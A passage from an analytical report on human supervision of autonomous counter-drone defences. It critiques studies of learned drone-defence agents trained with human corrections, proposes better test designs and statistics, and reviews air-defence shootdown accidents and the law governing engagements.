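| Hand-written program | 60% | 53% |
| One person controlling all five drones | 62% | 64% |
| Agents that learned alone | 74% or about 90% | 74% or about 80% |
| Agents taught with 2,500 agent flights | 91% | – |
| Agents taught with 500 human and 2,000 agent flights | 96% | – |
| Agents taught with 500 human flights | – | 84% |
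| Agents taught with 500 agent flights | – | 86% |
| Agents taught with 500 corrected flights | – | 95% |
| Operator and trained agent together | – | Not reported |

Agents that learned alone have two figures because the sources differ. The thesis gives 74.18% with the same standard deviation for both scenarios, so at least one of these entries is probably a copying error. In the text of both versions, these agents reached about 90% and 80% after 3,500 episodes. The text also gives the benefit of corrections as 10%, but the thesis's table implies 21 percentage points.

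Teaching also shortened training. In the simple scenario, agents taught with 2,500 agent flights passed 90% after 1,600 episodes, compared with 3,500 for agents that learned alone. In the complex scenario, agents taught with corrected flights passed 80% within 1,000 episodes. Islam and colleagues say that agents learning alone needed at least 5,000, although they give 3,500 elsewhere.

This comparison leaves out the training of the agent that people corrected. If that took 3,500 episodes, the corrected method needs 3,500 episodes of training, 500 corrected flights and another 1,000 episodes of training, or 5,000 in all, which is no fewer than learning alone. The method does need fewer episodes overall if engineers reuse the corrected flights to train several later agents.

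The hand-written program was a weak opponent. A defender can't catch an intruder of the same speed by following it, and this program lost to novices. A rule that kept the defenders spread out between the intruder and the zone might do much better, so these results don't show that learned agents beat hand-written rules in general.

### Checking the statistics

Islam and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test to check whether one method was better than another. The test compares every result from one method with every result from the other and counts how often each is higher, with ties counting as half. Five training runs per method give only 25 comparisons, but the original paper reports counts as high as 5,754.5, so the researchers must have entered many test results from each run as if they were independent. Success rates measured 100 episodes apart in the same run are closely related, and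 treating them as independent makes a difference between methods look more certain than it is.

Some of the printed effect sizes are also wrong. The effect size runs from 0, for no difference, to 1, when one method always does better:

effect size = 1 − 2U ÷ (n₁ × n₂)

Here U is the number of comparisons that went against the better method, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results. Most rows for the complex scenario fit 21 results per method, or 441 comparisons. When agents taught with corrections are compared with agents that learned alone, U is 1, so the effect size should be 1 − 2 ÷ 441, or 0.995. The paper prints 0.0, which would mean no effect, but this is almost certainly a misprint. The U of 2,050.5 for the simple scenario is harder to explain, because two other rows for that scenario fit 40 results per method, which allow only 1,600 comparisons.

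The thesis repeats the tests with one result per training run, and the main finding still holds. Each of the five agents taught with corrections finished with a higher success rate than any of the five that learned alone or the five taught with human demonstrations. If two methods were equally good, all five agents from one would outperform all five from the other by chance about once in 126 tries.

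The evidence that human demonstrations help agents learn is weaker than it first appeared. In the thesis, agents taught with demonstrations did better over the whole course of training than agents that learned alone (p = 0.036), but their final success rate is no longer significantly higher (p = 0.67). Five runs are too few to rule out a useful benefit. The agents' networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units, so running the training fifty times should be feasible.

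The most informative comparison is between corrected flights and the trained agent's own flights, because both start from a trained agent. Agents taught with corrected flights finished at 95%, and those taught with the trained agent's own flights finished at 86% (p = 0.036). People's corrections probably explain much of this gap, but the selection of episodes might too. The researchers kept only wins, so the corrected flights may include hard episodes that the agent would have lost on its own. Seeing more hard episodes might help agents regardless of who flies them.

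Islam and colleagues analyse 500 winning corrected episodes, but eleven people flying 30 to 40 episodes each would produce at most 440, even if they won every one. Either some of them flew more than 40, or other people also contributed.

### The missing success rate

Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration beats both people alone and fully autonomous agents. In the tests behind the 95% figure, however, the agents were fully autonomous in flight, and people had contributed only through the recorded corrections. The result supports using people to teach the agents, but the tests did not measure whether a live operator improves the defence.

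An operator can also make a good agent worse. If a is the agent's success rate alone, then

team success = a + (1 − a) × share of losses rescued − a × share of wins spoiled

If the agent wins 85% of episodes alone, an operator who turns 40% of its losses into wins adds 6 percentage points. If the same operator also spoils 5% of the agent's wins through needless or clumsy takeovers, the team loses 4.25 points and finishes at 86.75%. If the operator spoils 8%, the team finishes at 84.2%, slightly below the agent alone. With a better agent, the operator has to make fewer mistakes for the team to outperform the agent alone.

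The researchers may already have the data to test whether the human-agent team works. They recorded people correcting a trained agent, so they could calculate a success rate by dividing the number of corrected episodes won by the number flown. El Moujtahid and colleagues list running people and trained agents together, for testing and validation, as one of the software's four uses, but the experiments they describe cover only trained agents and demonstrations. The thesis mentions that the researchers had submitted the work to *Neural Computing and Applications*, but gives no success rate for the live human-agent team.

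### What eleven people said about their workload

Thirty people agreed to take part in the workload study, and eleven finished it. About 80% had no experience with drone control or defence, though 90% knew AI and games. In the first round, each person controlled all the defenders for 30 to 40 episodes. In the second, they corrected a trained agent for another 30 to 40. After each round, they filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire, whose six scales were scored from 1 to 21.

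People reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting, and felt that they performed better. Physical demand was about the same. The clearest difference was in mental demand, which was rated lower for correcting in 113 of the 121 possible pairings of a first-round and a second-round rating. The evidence on time pressure was much weaker (p = 0.043) and would not remain significant after the usual adjustment for testing six scales at once.

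Participants always flew alone first and corrected the agent second, after half an hour or more of practice. Suppose practice lowers a workload rating by 3 points and the trained agent lowers it by 2. Ratings would then drop by 5, and the agent's share of that drop would be unknown. If half the participants corrected first, their ratings would fall by 1 point when they switched to flying alone, because practice would lower them by 3 and losing the agent would raise them by 2. Flying alone would then seem 5 points harder than correcting in one group and 1 point easier in the other. The average of these differences is 2 points, which is the agent's actual effect.

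The questionnaire made this worse by asking how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", even in the first round, when there was nothing to compare it with. The people who dropped out may also have been the ones who found the task hardest. Participants could pause the simulation or run it at one, two or five times normal speed. An intruder that takes 100 seconds to arrive at normal speed takes 20 at the highest, so ratings of time pressure depend partly on the speed each participant chose.

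Correcting a competent agent is still likely to be less tiring than directing five drones by hand. It is more useful to measure how much an operator achieves for a given workload, because an operator who ignored the drones and let the agent fly would also report very little effort. Islam and colleagues don't give the number of takeovers, which would distinguish this from good supervision.

### Advice from stand-in programs

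In the follow-up, Arabneydi and colleagues tested how much advice agents should receive during training. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes, saved a copy after every ten, and repeated the process ten times. Some agents received advice, in the form of actions and rewards, at random moments.

Agents that received advice 10% of the time learned faster and won more often than agents that received none. Agents advised 20% of the time did better still, and their results varied less across the ten repetitions. Agents advised 100% of the time only imitated and did poorly in new situations. Arabneydi and colleagues show these results as curves without stating the final success rates. They conclude that there can be too much advice as well as too little, but they tested nothing between 20% and 100%, so the best amount could lie anywhere in that range.

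Two programs stood in for the human adviser, and the researchers planned to replace them with people later. A program gives advice immediately and always gives the same advice in the same situation. People are slower and less consistent, so the best share of advice may be quite different with human advisers. Some of the benefit may also come from copying an agent that had already learned the task.

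### One overload attack and one decoy attack

Arabneydi and colleagues present the overload attack by 100 intruders and the decoy attack by three, both described earlier, as examples of human-AI cooperation. Their only evidence is drawings of the drones' flight paths.

A single win, like the one in the overload attack, is weak evidence of reliability. A defence that wins only one battle in twenty still has a 5% chance of winning the one that researchers happen to record. There was also no comparison group. The defenders had trained with 20% advice, but agents trained without any might also have won, so the win doesn't show that the advice helped. Arabneydi and colleagues argue that no human operator could have stopped such an attack in real time. That is a good argument for automation, but the win is little evidence of how well humans and agents cooperate, since the agents' only advisers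 had been programs.

For the decoy attack, the paper does compare the agents with and without an operator, but only in one run each. The agents lost alone and won with the operator's help. If the operator made no difference and each run had an even chance of a win, this pattern would still appear a quarter of the time. The paper also doesn't say whether the operator had been told which intruder was real, which would have made it easy to send a defender after it.

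A better version would mix decoy attacks with ordinary ones without telling operators which was coming. It would count both the decoys that operators recognised and the real attackers they mistook for decoys. An operator who has just seen three decoy attacks may become too suspicious and leave the nearest intruder alone when it is the dangerous one.

### A better test

The basic test should compare the agent alone, people alone, and the same agent with an operator. The attacks should be the same in all three conditions, and each operator should fly in both conditions that involve people, with half starting in each. The human-only condition should also give people a fair chance. One novice setting waypoints for five drones represents a trained crew poorly, so this condition could use several operators or give one operator prewritten plays like those in the OFFSET exercises.

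Operators should practise until their results stop improving, because otherwise the test partly measures how quickly they learn the controls. The simulation should run at normal speed without a pause button. Workload questions should cover the round just finished, and the software should log every takeover.

Some of the test attacks need to be new to both the agents and the operators. Islam and colleagues describe an enemy that plans its attack with knowledge of the defenders' strategy, but the intruder in both of their scenarios only follows waypoints. They tested agents on new random starting points within the same scenario. A stronger test would let a separate group probe the trained agent for weaknesses and use the attacks they find. Operators should face those attacks too, since the main argument for keeping operators is that they notice what agents miss.

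Test designers should also cut the radio link in some episodes, including just as an engagement is about to begin. If they did this in 100 episodes and the defenders won 80, the true success rate without a link would probably be between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious dependence on the operator.

Tests need to include civil traffic because a defence that attacks everything can have an excellent success rate against attackers. Suppose team A stops 95% of attackers and engages 2% of harmless drones, while team B stops 90% and engages 0.1%. Near an airport with one attacker and 1,000 harmless drones a year, team A would make 20 wrong engagements a year and team B would make one. Team A would let through one attacker every 20 years, and team B one every ten. Most airports would prefer team B. On a night with 200 attackers and 20 friendly drones, team A would let through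 10 attackers and team B 20. Team A would average about two wrong engagements every five such nights, so a commander might well prefer it.

Even the success rate can mislead when there are many intruders, because by the usual definition a team that stops 49 out of 50 has failed, just like one that stops none. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* instead adds up the damage to each zone, weighted by the zone's importance. This measure would show whether an operator helped the defenders protect the terminal even when some intruders got through.

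Testing operators' attention during a quiet watch requires long shifts in which an intruder rarely appears, rather than short episodes with an intruder in each. With one intruder per four-hour shift, observing 300 intruders would take 1,200 hours for each condition, or 30 people each working a 40-hour week. Researchers could use short episodes to test tactics and a smaller number of long shifts to test whether operators notice the intruder at all.

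### How many episodes are enough

Thirty test episodes give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the defenders win 24, their observed rate is 80%, but luck could easily have added or removed a few wins. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, this becomes (0.864 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128, which runs from about 63% to 90%. The researchers' averages over five runs are more precise than this, but a single point on one run's learning curve is not.

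Testing for rare mistakes takes far more episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. If one episode fails, the total required rises to about 473.

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no failures |
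|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row matters most for wrong engagements. An airport that sees 1,000 harmless drones a year would need a wrong-engagement rate below 0.1% to expect fewer than one wrong engagement a year. A simulation with ten harmless drones per episode could supply 3,000 encounters in 300 episodes. An operator who misreads the situation might misjudge several drones in the same episode, so the encounters would not be fully independent, and a careful test would use more episodes.

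Comparing two teams with similar success rates takes hundreds of episodes. Researchers need about 200 episodes per team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. They need about 435 per team for the same chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95%.

They can get more out of each episode by replaying the same attack with and without the operator. Suppose they do this with 200 attacks:

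| | Team wins | Team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone wins | 150 | 10 |
| Agent alone loses | 30 | 10 |

The agent stops 160 attacks alone and 180 with an operator's help. The operator changes the outcome of 40 attacks, turning 30 losses into wins and 10 wins into losses. If help and harm were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 450 such tests. Recordings of the 10 losses are also the most useful for training operators, because each shows an attack that the agent could have stopped alone.

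All these calculations assume independent episodes, but episodes flown by the same person are related. In the simple scenario, human success rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If each person flew about 35 episodes, luck alone would produce only about 8, so some people were probably much better than others. On these figures, differences between people account for about 9% of the variation in individual episodes. If 20 operators each fly 20 episodes, the number of episodes then has to be divided by

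1 + (20 − 1) × 0.09 ≈ 2.7

The 400 episodes give about as much information as 150 independent ones, so adding operators helps more than having the same few fly longer. In the complex scenario the standard deviation was only 7 points, about what chance would produce, so the correction there might be small.

### Field exercises

Simulated episodes take few resources to run, but real drones fail in ways that a simulator may not reproduce. According to the thesis, getting physical drones to work and communicate together would be much harder than getting them to learn in simulation. Field exercises can test how well physical drones do this, and armed forces held several large exercises in 2026.

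In September, the US military held the counter-drone exercise Falcon Peak 26.2 at Yuma Proving Ground. *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new element was Lattice, an autonomous command-and-control platform made by the defence company Anduril. In November, *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reported on NATO's FUSE event in Latvia, which demonstrated networked targeting and wider use of robots.

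In the airport simulator, an intruder is harmless as soon as a defender stops it. But after an interception in Latvia, a thermal camera followed a target representing a Shahed-136 as it lost height in a long glide. A drone that glides five metres for every metre it drops could travel another five kilometres from 1,000 metres up. A field test should therefore count an intruder as stopped only if it comes down outside the restricted zone.

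Published measurements of the operators in counter-drone exercises are hard to find, but researchers collected such measurements during real missions in the OFFSET exercise. The organisers of an air-defence exercise could learn a great deal with less equipment by logging when each alert appeared, when the operator responded and whether the response was right, and by adding some friendly drones that the operators don't expect. They could also run some attacks with the operator's controls disconnected, as long as a separate safety officer could still stop the drones.

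Few exercises could include 300 interceptions, but even 20 can show that a simulator is badly wrong. If it predicts a 90% success rate and the team stops only 12 of 20 intruders, the true rate is probably between 39% and 78%. This estimate is very imprecise, but if the simulator's 90% were correct, the team would do this badly in fewer than one exercise in a thousand.

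## How human supervision has failed in air defence

Much of the evidence on how supervision fails comes from accident inquiries, because exercises cannot reproduce the fear and confusion of a real attack. The best-documented accidents involve missile systems that shot down crewed aircraft. The systems' operators had much the same job as someone supervising air-defence drones. Software tracked objects in the sky, and a person had to approve or stop an engagement.

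### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft, and was climbing towards the ship on its normal route to Dubai.

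The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's recordings with what its crew reported or remembered.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude near launch | 12,000 to 13,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
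| Identification signal | Civil type throughout | Civil type, plus a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had aimed his identification equipment at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

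The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Before anyone reported that it was descending, one officer jumped up and said that it might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14. The first report of a descent came in the last 20 to 30 seconds. The large screen could not show altitude in real time, but the console in front of the officer advising the captain on air threats would have shown the aircraft climbing. That officer passed on the report without checking his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the colleagues who reported the descent.

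Investigators still disagree about why the crew reported a descent. The official inquiry suggests that a petty officer convinced he was tracking a fighter unconsciously fitted the data to that belief, or that he read out the falling distance as altitude. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives more weight to the software. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and may then have given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, anyone who called up 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft.

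The inquiry rejected the explanation that track numbers were mixed up, but its timeline gives that explanation some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The track was an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. A mix-up would not explain the altitude they reported, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

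The crew's mistake also reached the public. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first announced, wrongly, that the airliner had been diving and was outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system can run in semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, or automatic mode, which puts the human on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

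The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament, so the Patriot crew received no signal showing that the classification was wrong. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with such missiles, but according to Ding, nobody had fixed the problem or included it in operators' training.

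As a safeguard, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would check before anything fired. This depended on everyone remembering which mode the system was in, and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how it failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

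In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot mistakenly engaged two of them, or about one in 20,000. But those two made up 18% of the eleven targets it engaged. Because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered missiles, even a low error rate per sortie made a large share of the engagements mistaken. For the same reason, most drone alarms at an airport are false, since nearly every drone there is harmless.

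### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 short-range missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be flying towards the city. The operator reported the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, without the permission that the rules required. Canada and Ukraine criticised the Iranian investigation as incomplete, so this account is less certain than those of the American cases.

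### USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case happened in the Red Sea in December 2024, and the US Navy published its inquiry a year later. USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

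That evening the strike group had used some of its jets to defend against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces, who had responded to American strikes sooner than the crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours, that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

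Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order the crew to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within the first minute or two, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet, but the crew had also targeted a third jet. According to a summary of the inquiry published by Seawaves, a lack of "forceful backup" was also to blame, meaning nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake firmly enough.

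### Trust and lost skill

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 accidents. He traces the operators' over-trust to Patriot's apparent success. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be an enemy weapon. The Army at first told crews not to use that mode in Patriot's much more crowded airspace. Then Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

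After that war the Army also reduced operators' training and used less experienced crews. Hawley recalls that he warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Defense Science Board independently found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The earlier study of drone explanations showed that it is hard to notice when software is wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to notice such an error.

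Operators who mostly watch also lose the skills they need when they have to step in. Combat gives them little practice. In Iraq, about 60 Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets in 30 days, a rate of one target per battery every five or six months. Training therefore has to supply nearly all their experience, but before 2003 it consisted largely of what an Army board criticised as "rote drills". Crews learned the correct sequence of steps but had little practice with ambiguous cases.

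The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and teaches operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Current crews may be better prepared.

### Pressure to fire

Commanders know that their own people can die if they hold fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The frigate's captain had watched the jet approach and decided not to engage it. The Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first, and a year later the captain of the Vincennes had the Stark attack in mind.

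Even so, he did not fire at the first opportunity. He had asked for permission to engage at 20 nautical miles, then waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, partly because his crew had detected no fighter radar. At the airliner's speed, the wait gave him about another minute and a half. Extra time improves a decision only if somebody uses it to check the evidence, but he spent much of it on the gunboats, and the advice he received got worse.

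A second ship, the frigate USS Sides, had the same aircraft on its radar. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was not going to pass close to his ship. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight, but nobody told the Vincennes. It was easier to be calm on the Sides because the airliner was not approaching it. But a person under less pressure can be a useful check on someone under a lot, provided that the two are talking.

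### What the displays left out

A label such as "F-14" or "unknown" does not show how strong the evidence for it is. The F-14 label on the Vincennes was based on a signal that appeared once or twice and never returned, but it looked the same on the screen as a label based on ten consistent readings would have.

The meaning of "unknown" depends on whether the identification equipment works. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the area for every hostile one, and hostile aircraft never send a friendly reply. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 1% of the time, then for an aircraft that doesn't reply

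odds that it is friendly = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to 1

That is a 9% chance that it is friendly. If faulty equipment makes friendly aircraft fail to reply half the time, the odds become 10 × 0.5 = 5 to 1, or an 83% chance. The screen would show "unknown" in both cases. The Gettysburg's crew believed that the equipment was working, so they probably treated a missing reply as much stronger evidence of an enemy than it was. A display that showed the recent failure rate next to the label would have given them a reason to hesitate.

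Hidden faults can also stop a defence from firing. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The system had run continuously for so long that a growing timing error in its software prevented it from tracking missiles precisely. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

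### The argument that human control has become meaningless

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that such accidents follow from the way automation has changed the operator's job. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems from around the world: eleven short-range systems, eleven that defend wider areas and six that stop ballistic missiles. Over several decades, upgrades moved more of the finding, tracking and selecting of targets to software. Bode and Watts describe the role left to operators as "minimal but impossibly complex".

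The operator may only have to approve or cancel an engagement, but a good decision requires understanding how the software reached its conclusion, knowing what else is in the sky and spotting any error, all in very little time. Several short-range systems can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. Bode and Watts conclude that a person cannot deliberate in that time, and that armed forces have come to accept the operator's reduced role as normal without openly deciding to.

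One proposal sets three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. The Patriot crews of 2003 met none of these conditions well.

The catalogue supports the claim about speed better than the claim about accidents. It draws on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and records what systems can do in automatic mode, which may differ from how crews use them. The six-second figure also does not match the accidents with known timings. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. Time was short in both cases, but false information contributed more to the shootdowns.

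Bode and Watts chose their case studies because they ended in disaster. Cases in which an operator stopped a wrong engagement rarely lead to public inquiries, so the accidents cannot show how often supervision works. They do show that having a person present does not guarantee effective supervision, and Hawley calls a system with an inadequately trained crew a "de facto fully automated system".

### Whether more automation would have helped

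The Vincennes shootdown is the strongest case for the opposite view, which favours more automation. The software had the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew got it wrong. The official inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. On this view, human error killed the passengers, and a more automated system would have saved them.

That may be right about the altitude, but Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft and could not do so. The designers of an automatic rule would still have had to decide how it should treat an unidentified aircraft that was approaching during a battle and not answering warnings. Whether the system would have fired depends on how they had weighed the aircraft's climb against those other signs.

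In the other accidents, the software or its inputs were wrong, so giving the software the final decision would probably have led to the same result. Simpler kinds of automation could have helped in all five accidents.

| Accident | Main source of the error | Would automatic engagement have prevented it? | Automatic check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Crew's spoken reports | Possibly | Showing "climbing" on the large screen |
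| Tornado | Software's classification | No | Comparing the track with expected return flights |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False radar track | No, the system fired automatically | Requiring a second radar to confirm the track |
| Ukraine International 752 | Misaligned launcher, lost message | Probably not | Comparing the launcher's heading with a compass; blocking fire without permission |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Failed data link and identification | Probably not | Warning that a missing reply means little |

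These checks are easier to design after an accident, and each would sometimes delay a justified engagement. But at least one was available before the accident. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis, pressed for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without it, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves by comparing altitudes taken at different times.

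Ding uses this history to argue that blaming "human error" or "too much automation" overlooks earlier causes in how the system was developed. The US military usually fixed a system's requirements early and brought in its users near the end, when changing the design was expensive. This is a good reason to have operators of air-defence drones try a rough version of the screen before engineers finish the software. But a flawed development process does not excuse every mistake made on the day, since the adviser on the Vincennes could have found the correct altitude by looking down.

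The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement in Patriot after 2003, but operators can also be too involved. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, in which operators who insist on checking everything would be overwhelmed. It is better for a crew to adjust its trust to the situation, relying on the software during a mass attack and questioning it when most of the traffic is friendly.

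### Warning signs in service

Warnings preceded several of these accidents. Pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. There were reports of near misses in 1991, and the Gettysburg's strike group had known about its faulty equipment for weeks. The manager of a drone-defence team should therefore record near misses and equipment faults, including those reported by other airspace users, and watch for four signs among the operators.

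An approval rate near 100% can be a sign that an operator is not checking the software's requests to engage, depending on how often the software is wrong. If 5% of requests are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an operator who has approved 100 in a row has almost certainly approved a mistake. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 90%, and a careful operator could easily have the same record. Managers can test whether operators are checking by mixing recorded cases with known errors into training sessions. An operator who catches only four of 20 errors, when a careful one might catch 18, is mostly approving requests without checking them.

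Falling decision times are also ambiguous, because people get faster with practice. Comparing easy and difficult cases helps. If an operator used to take 8 seconds over clear pictures and 20 over blurred ones, and now takes 4 over both, the operator is no longer taking extra care with the blurred ones. The log should also record whether the operator opened the camera picture before approving.

When operators override the software's choice without giving a reason, they may distrust good software or have noticed a fault. If 24 of a month's 30 overrides concern drones approaching from the north, the cause may be a misaligned sensor or a police drone route that nobody entered into the system. Operators can record a short reason after each incident, when they have time. Before the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, crews had regularly switched off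 its touch-screen steering to avoid accidental rudder changes. Managers should report such workarounds to the engineers as evidence about the design.

The last sign is that an operator has not worked without the software for a long time. Managers can record when the operator last used each skill unaided, such as identifying a drone from raw radar and camera data or directing a defender by hand. They can then switch the automation off partway through a simulated attack and measure how long the operator takes to locate every drone and make a correct decision. The attacks should be unfamiliar, because an operator who has memorised the drill may pass the test but fail in an unexpected situation. If regaining control takes 40 seconds and intruders typically arrive in 30, the site's emergency plan cannot rely on that operator taking over.

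## Law, policy and responsibility for an engagement

When an operator cannot take over in time, somebody still has to answer for what the drones do. The rules that apply depend first on whether there is an armed conflict. Soldiers defending an airfield in wartime follow the law of war, while police guarding a civil airport follow stricter rules on the use of force, even if they use the same drones and software.

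### Three duties in armed conflict

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, is the fullest statement of the law. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down an incoming drone is therefore legally an attack, and whoever plans or decides on it has duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

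The duty of distinction is to attack only military targets. A police drone looking for a missing child is normally a civilian object, so nobody may deliberately attack it. Rules of engagement, not distinction, protect friendly military aircraft such as the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For air-defence drones, that harm depends mostly on where the wreckage will fall. A commander could accept some risk to people on the ground to stop a Shahed heading for a full terminal, but not to stop a small drone photographing the fence.

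Precaution means doing everything feasible to check what the target is, choosing methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time available. When an operator has only six seconds, most precautions, such as entering police flights into the system and choosing where wreckage may fall, have to come earlier.

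*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies from 2013 to 2023, concludes that attempts to turn these rules into software have mostly failed, and that there is no practical way to automate the judgement of proportionality. Studies from those years are weak evidence of what current AI can do. But even with better software, people would still have to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, which is the main difficulty.

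The protocol also requires states to review every new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A drone that cannot tell a police drone from an attacker's might pass review for use in closed airspace during a war, but not over a city where normal activity continues. A useful review therefore states the conditions under which the weapon is lawful.

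### Police and airports in peacetime

Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows much less force. The United Nations' principles for law enforcement permit intentional lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Police cannot justify a risk to bystanders by pointing to a military advantage. Destroying an empty drone kills nobody directly, but the falling wreckage might, so police may engage one over a crowd only to prevent a comparable danger.

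Courts may also examine how the authorities prepared. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), a case about soldiers who shot three suspected bombers, the European Court of Human Rights faulted the planning of the operation rather than the soldiers who fired. In an airport case, a court could ask why one operator was supervising five drones or why nobody had entered the police routes.

An airport may have no right to engage drones. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one without legal authority can be a federal crime, and Congress has granted that authority only to particular agencies. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons binds only the Department of Defense. When the policy came out in 2023, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that no government-wide policy covered such weapons in law enforcement or border control.

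The Pentagon's policy applies to drones that guard domestic military bases, such as those in Virginia, but the law of war does not apply there in peacetime. A base's commander therefore cannot rely on that law's relatively permissive rule on civilian harm.

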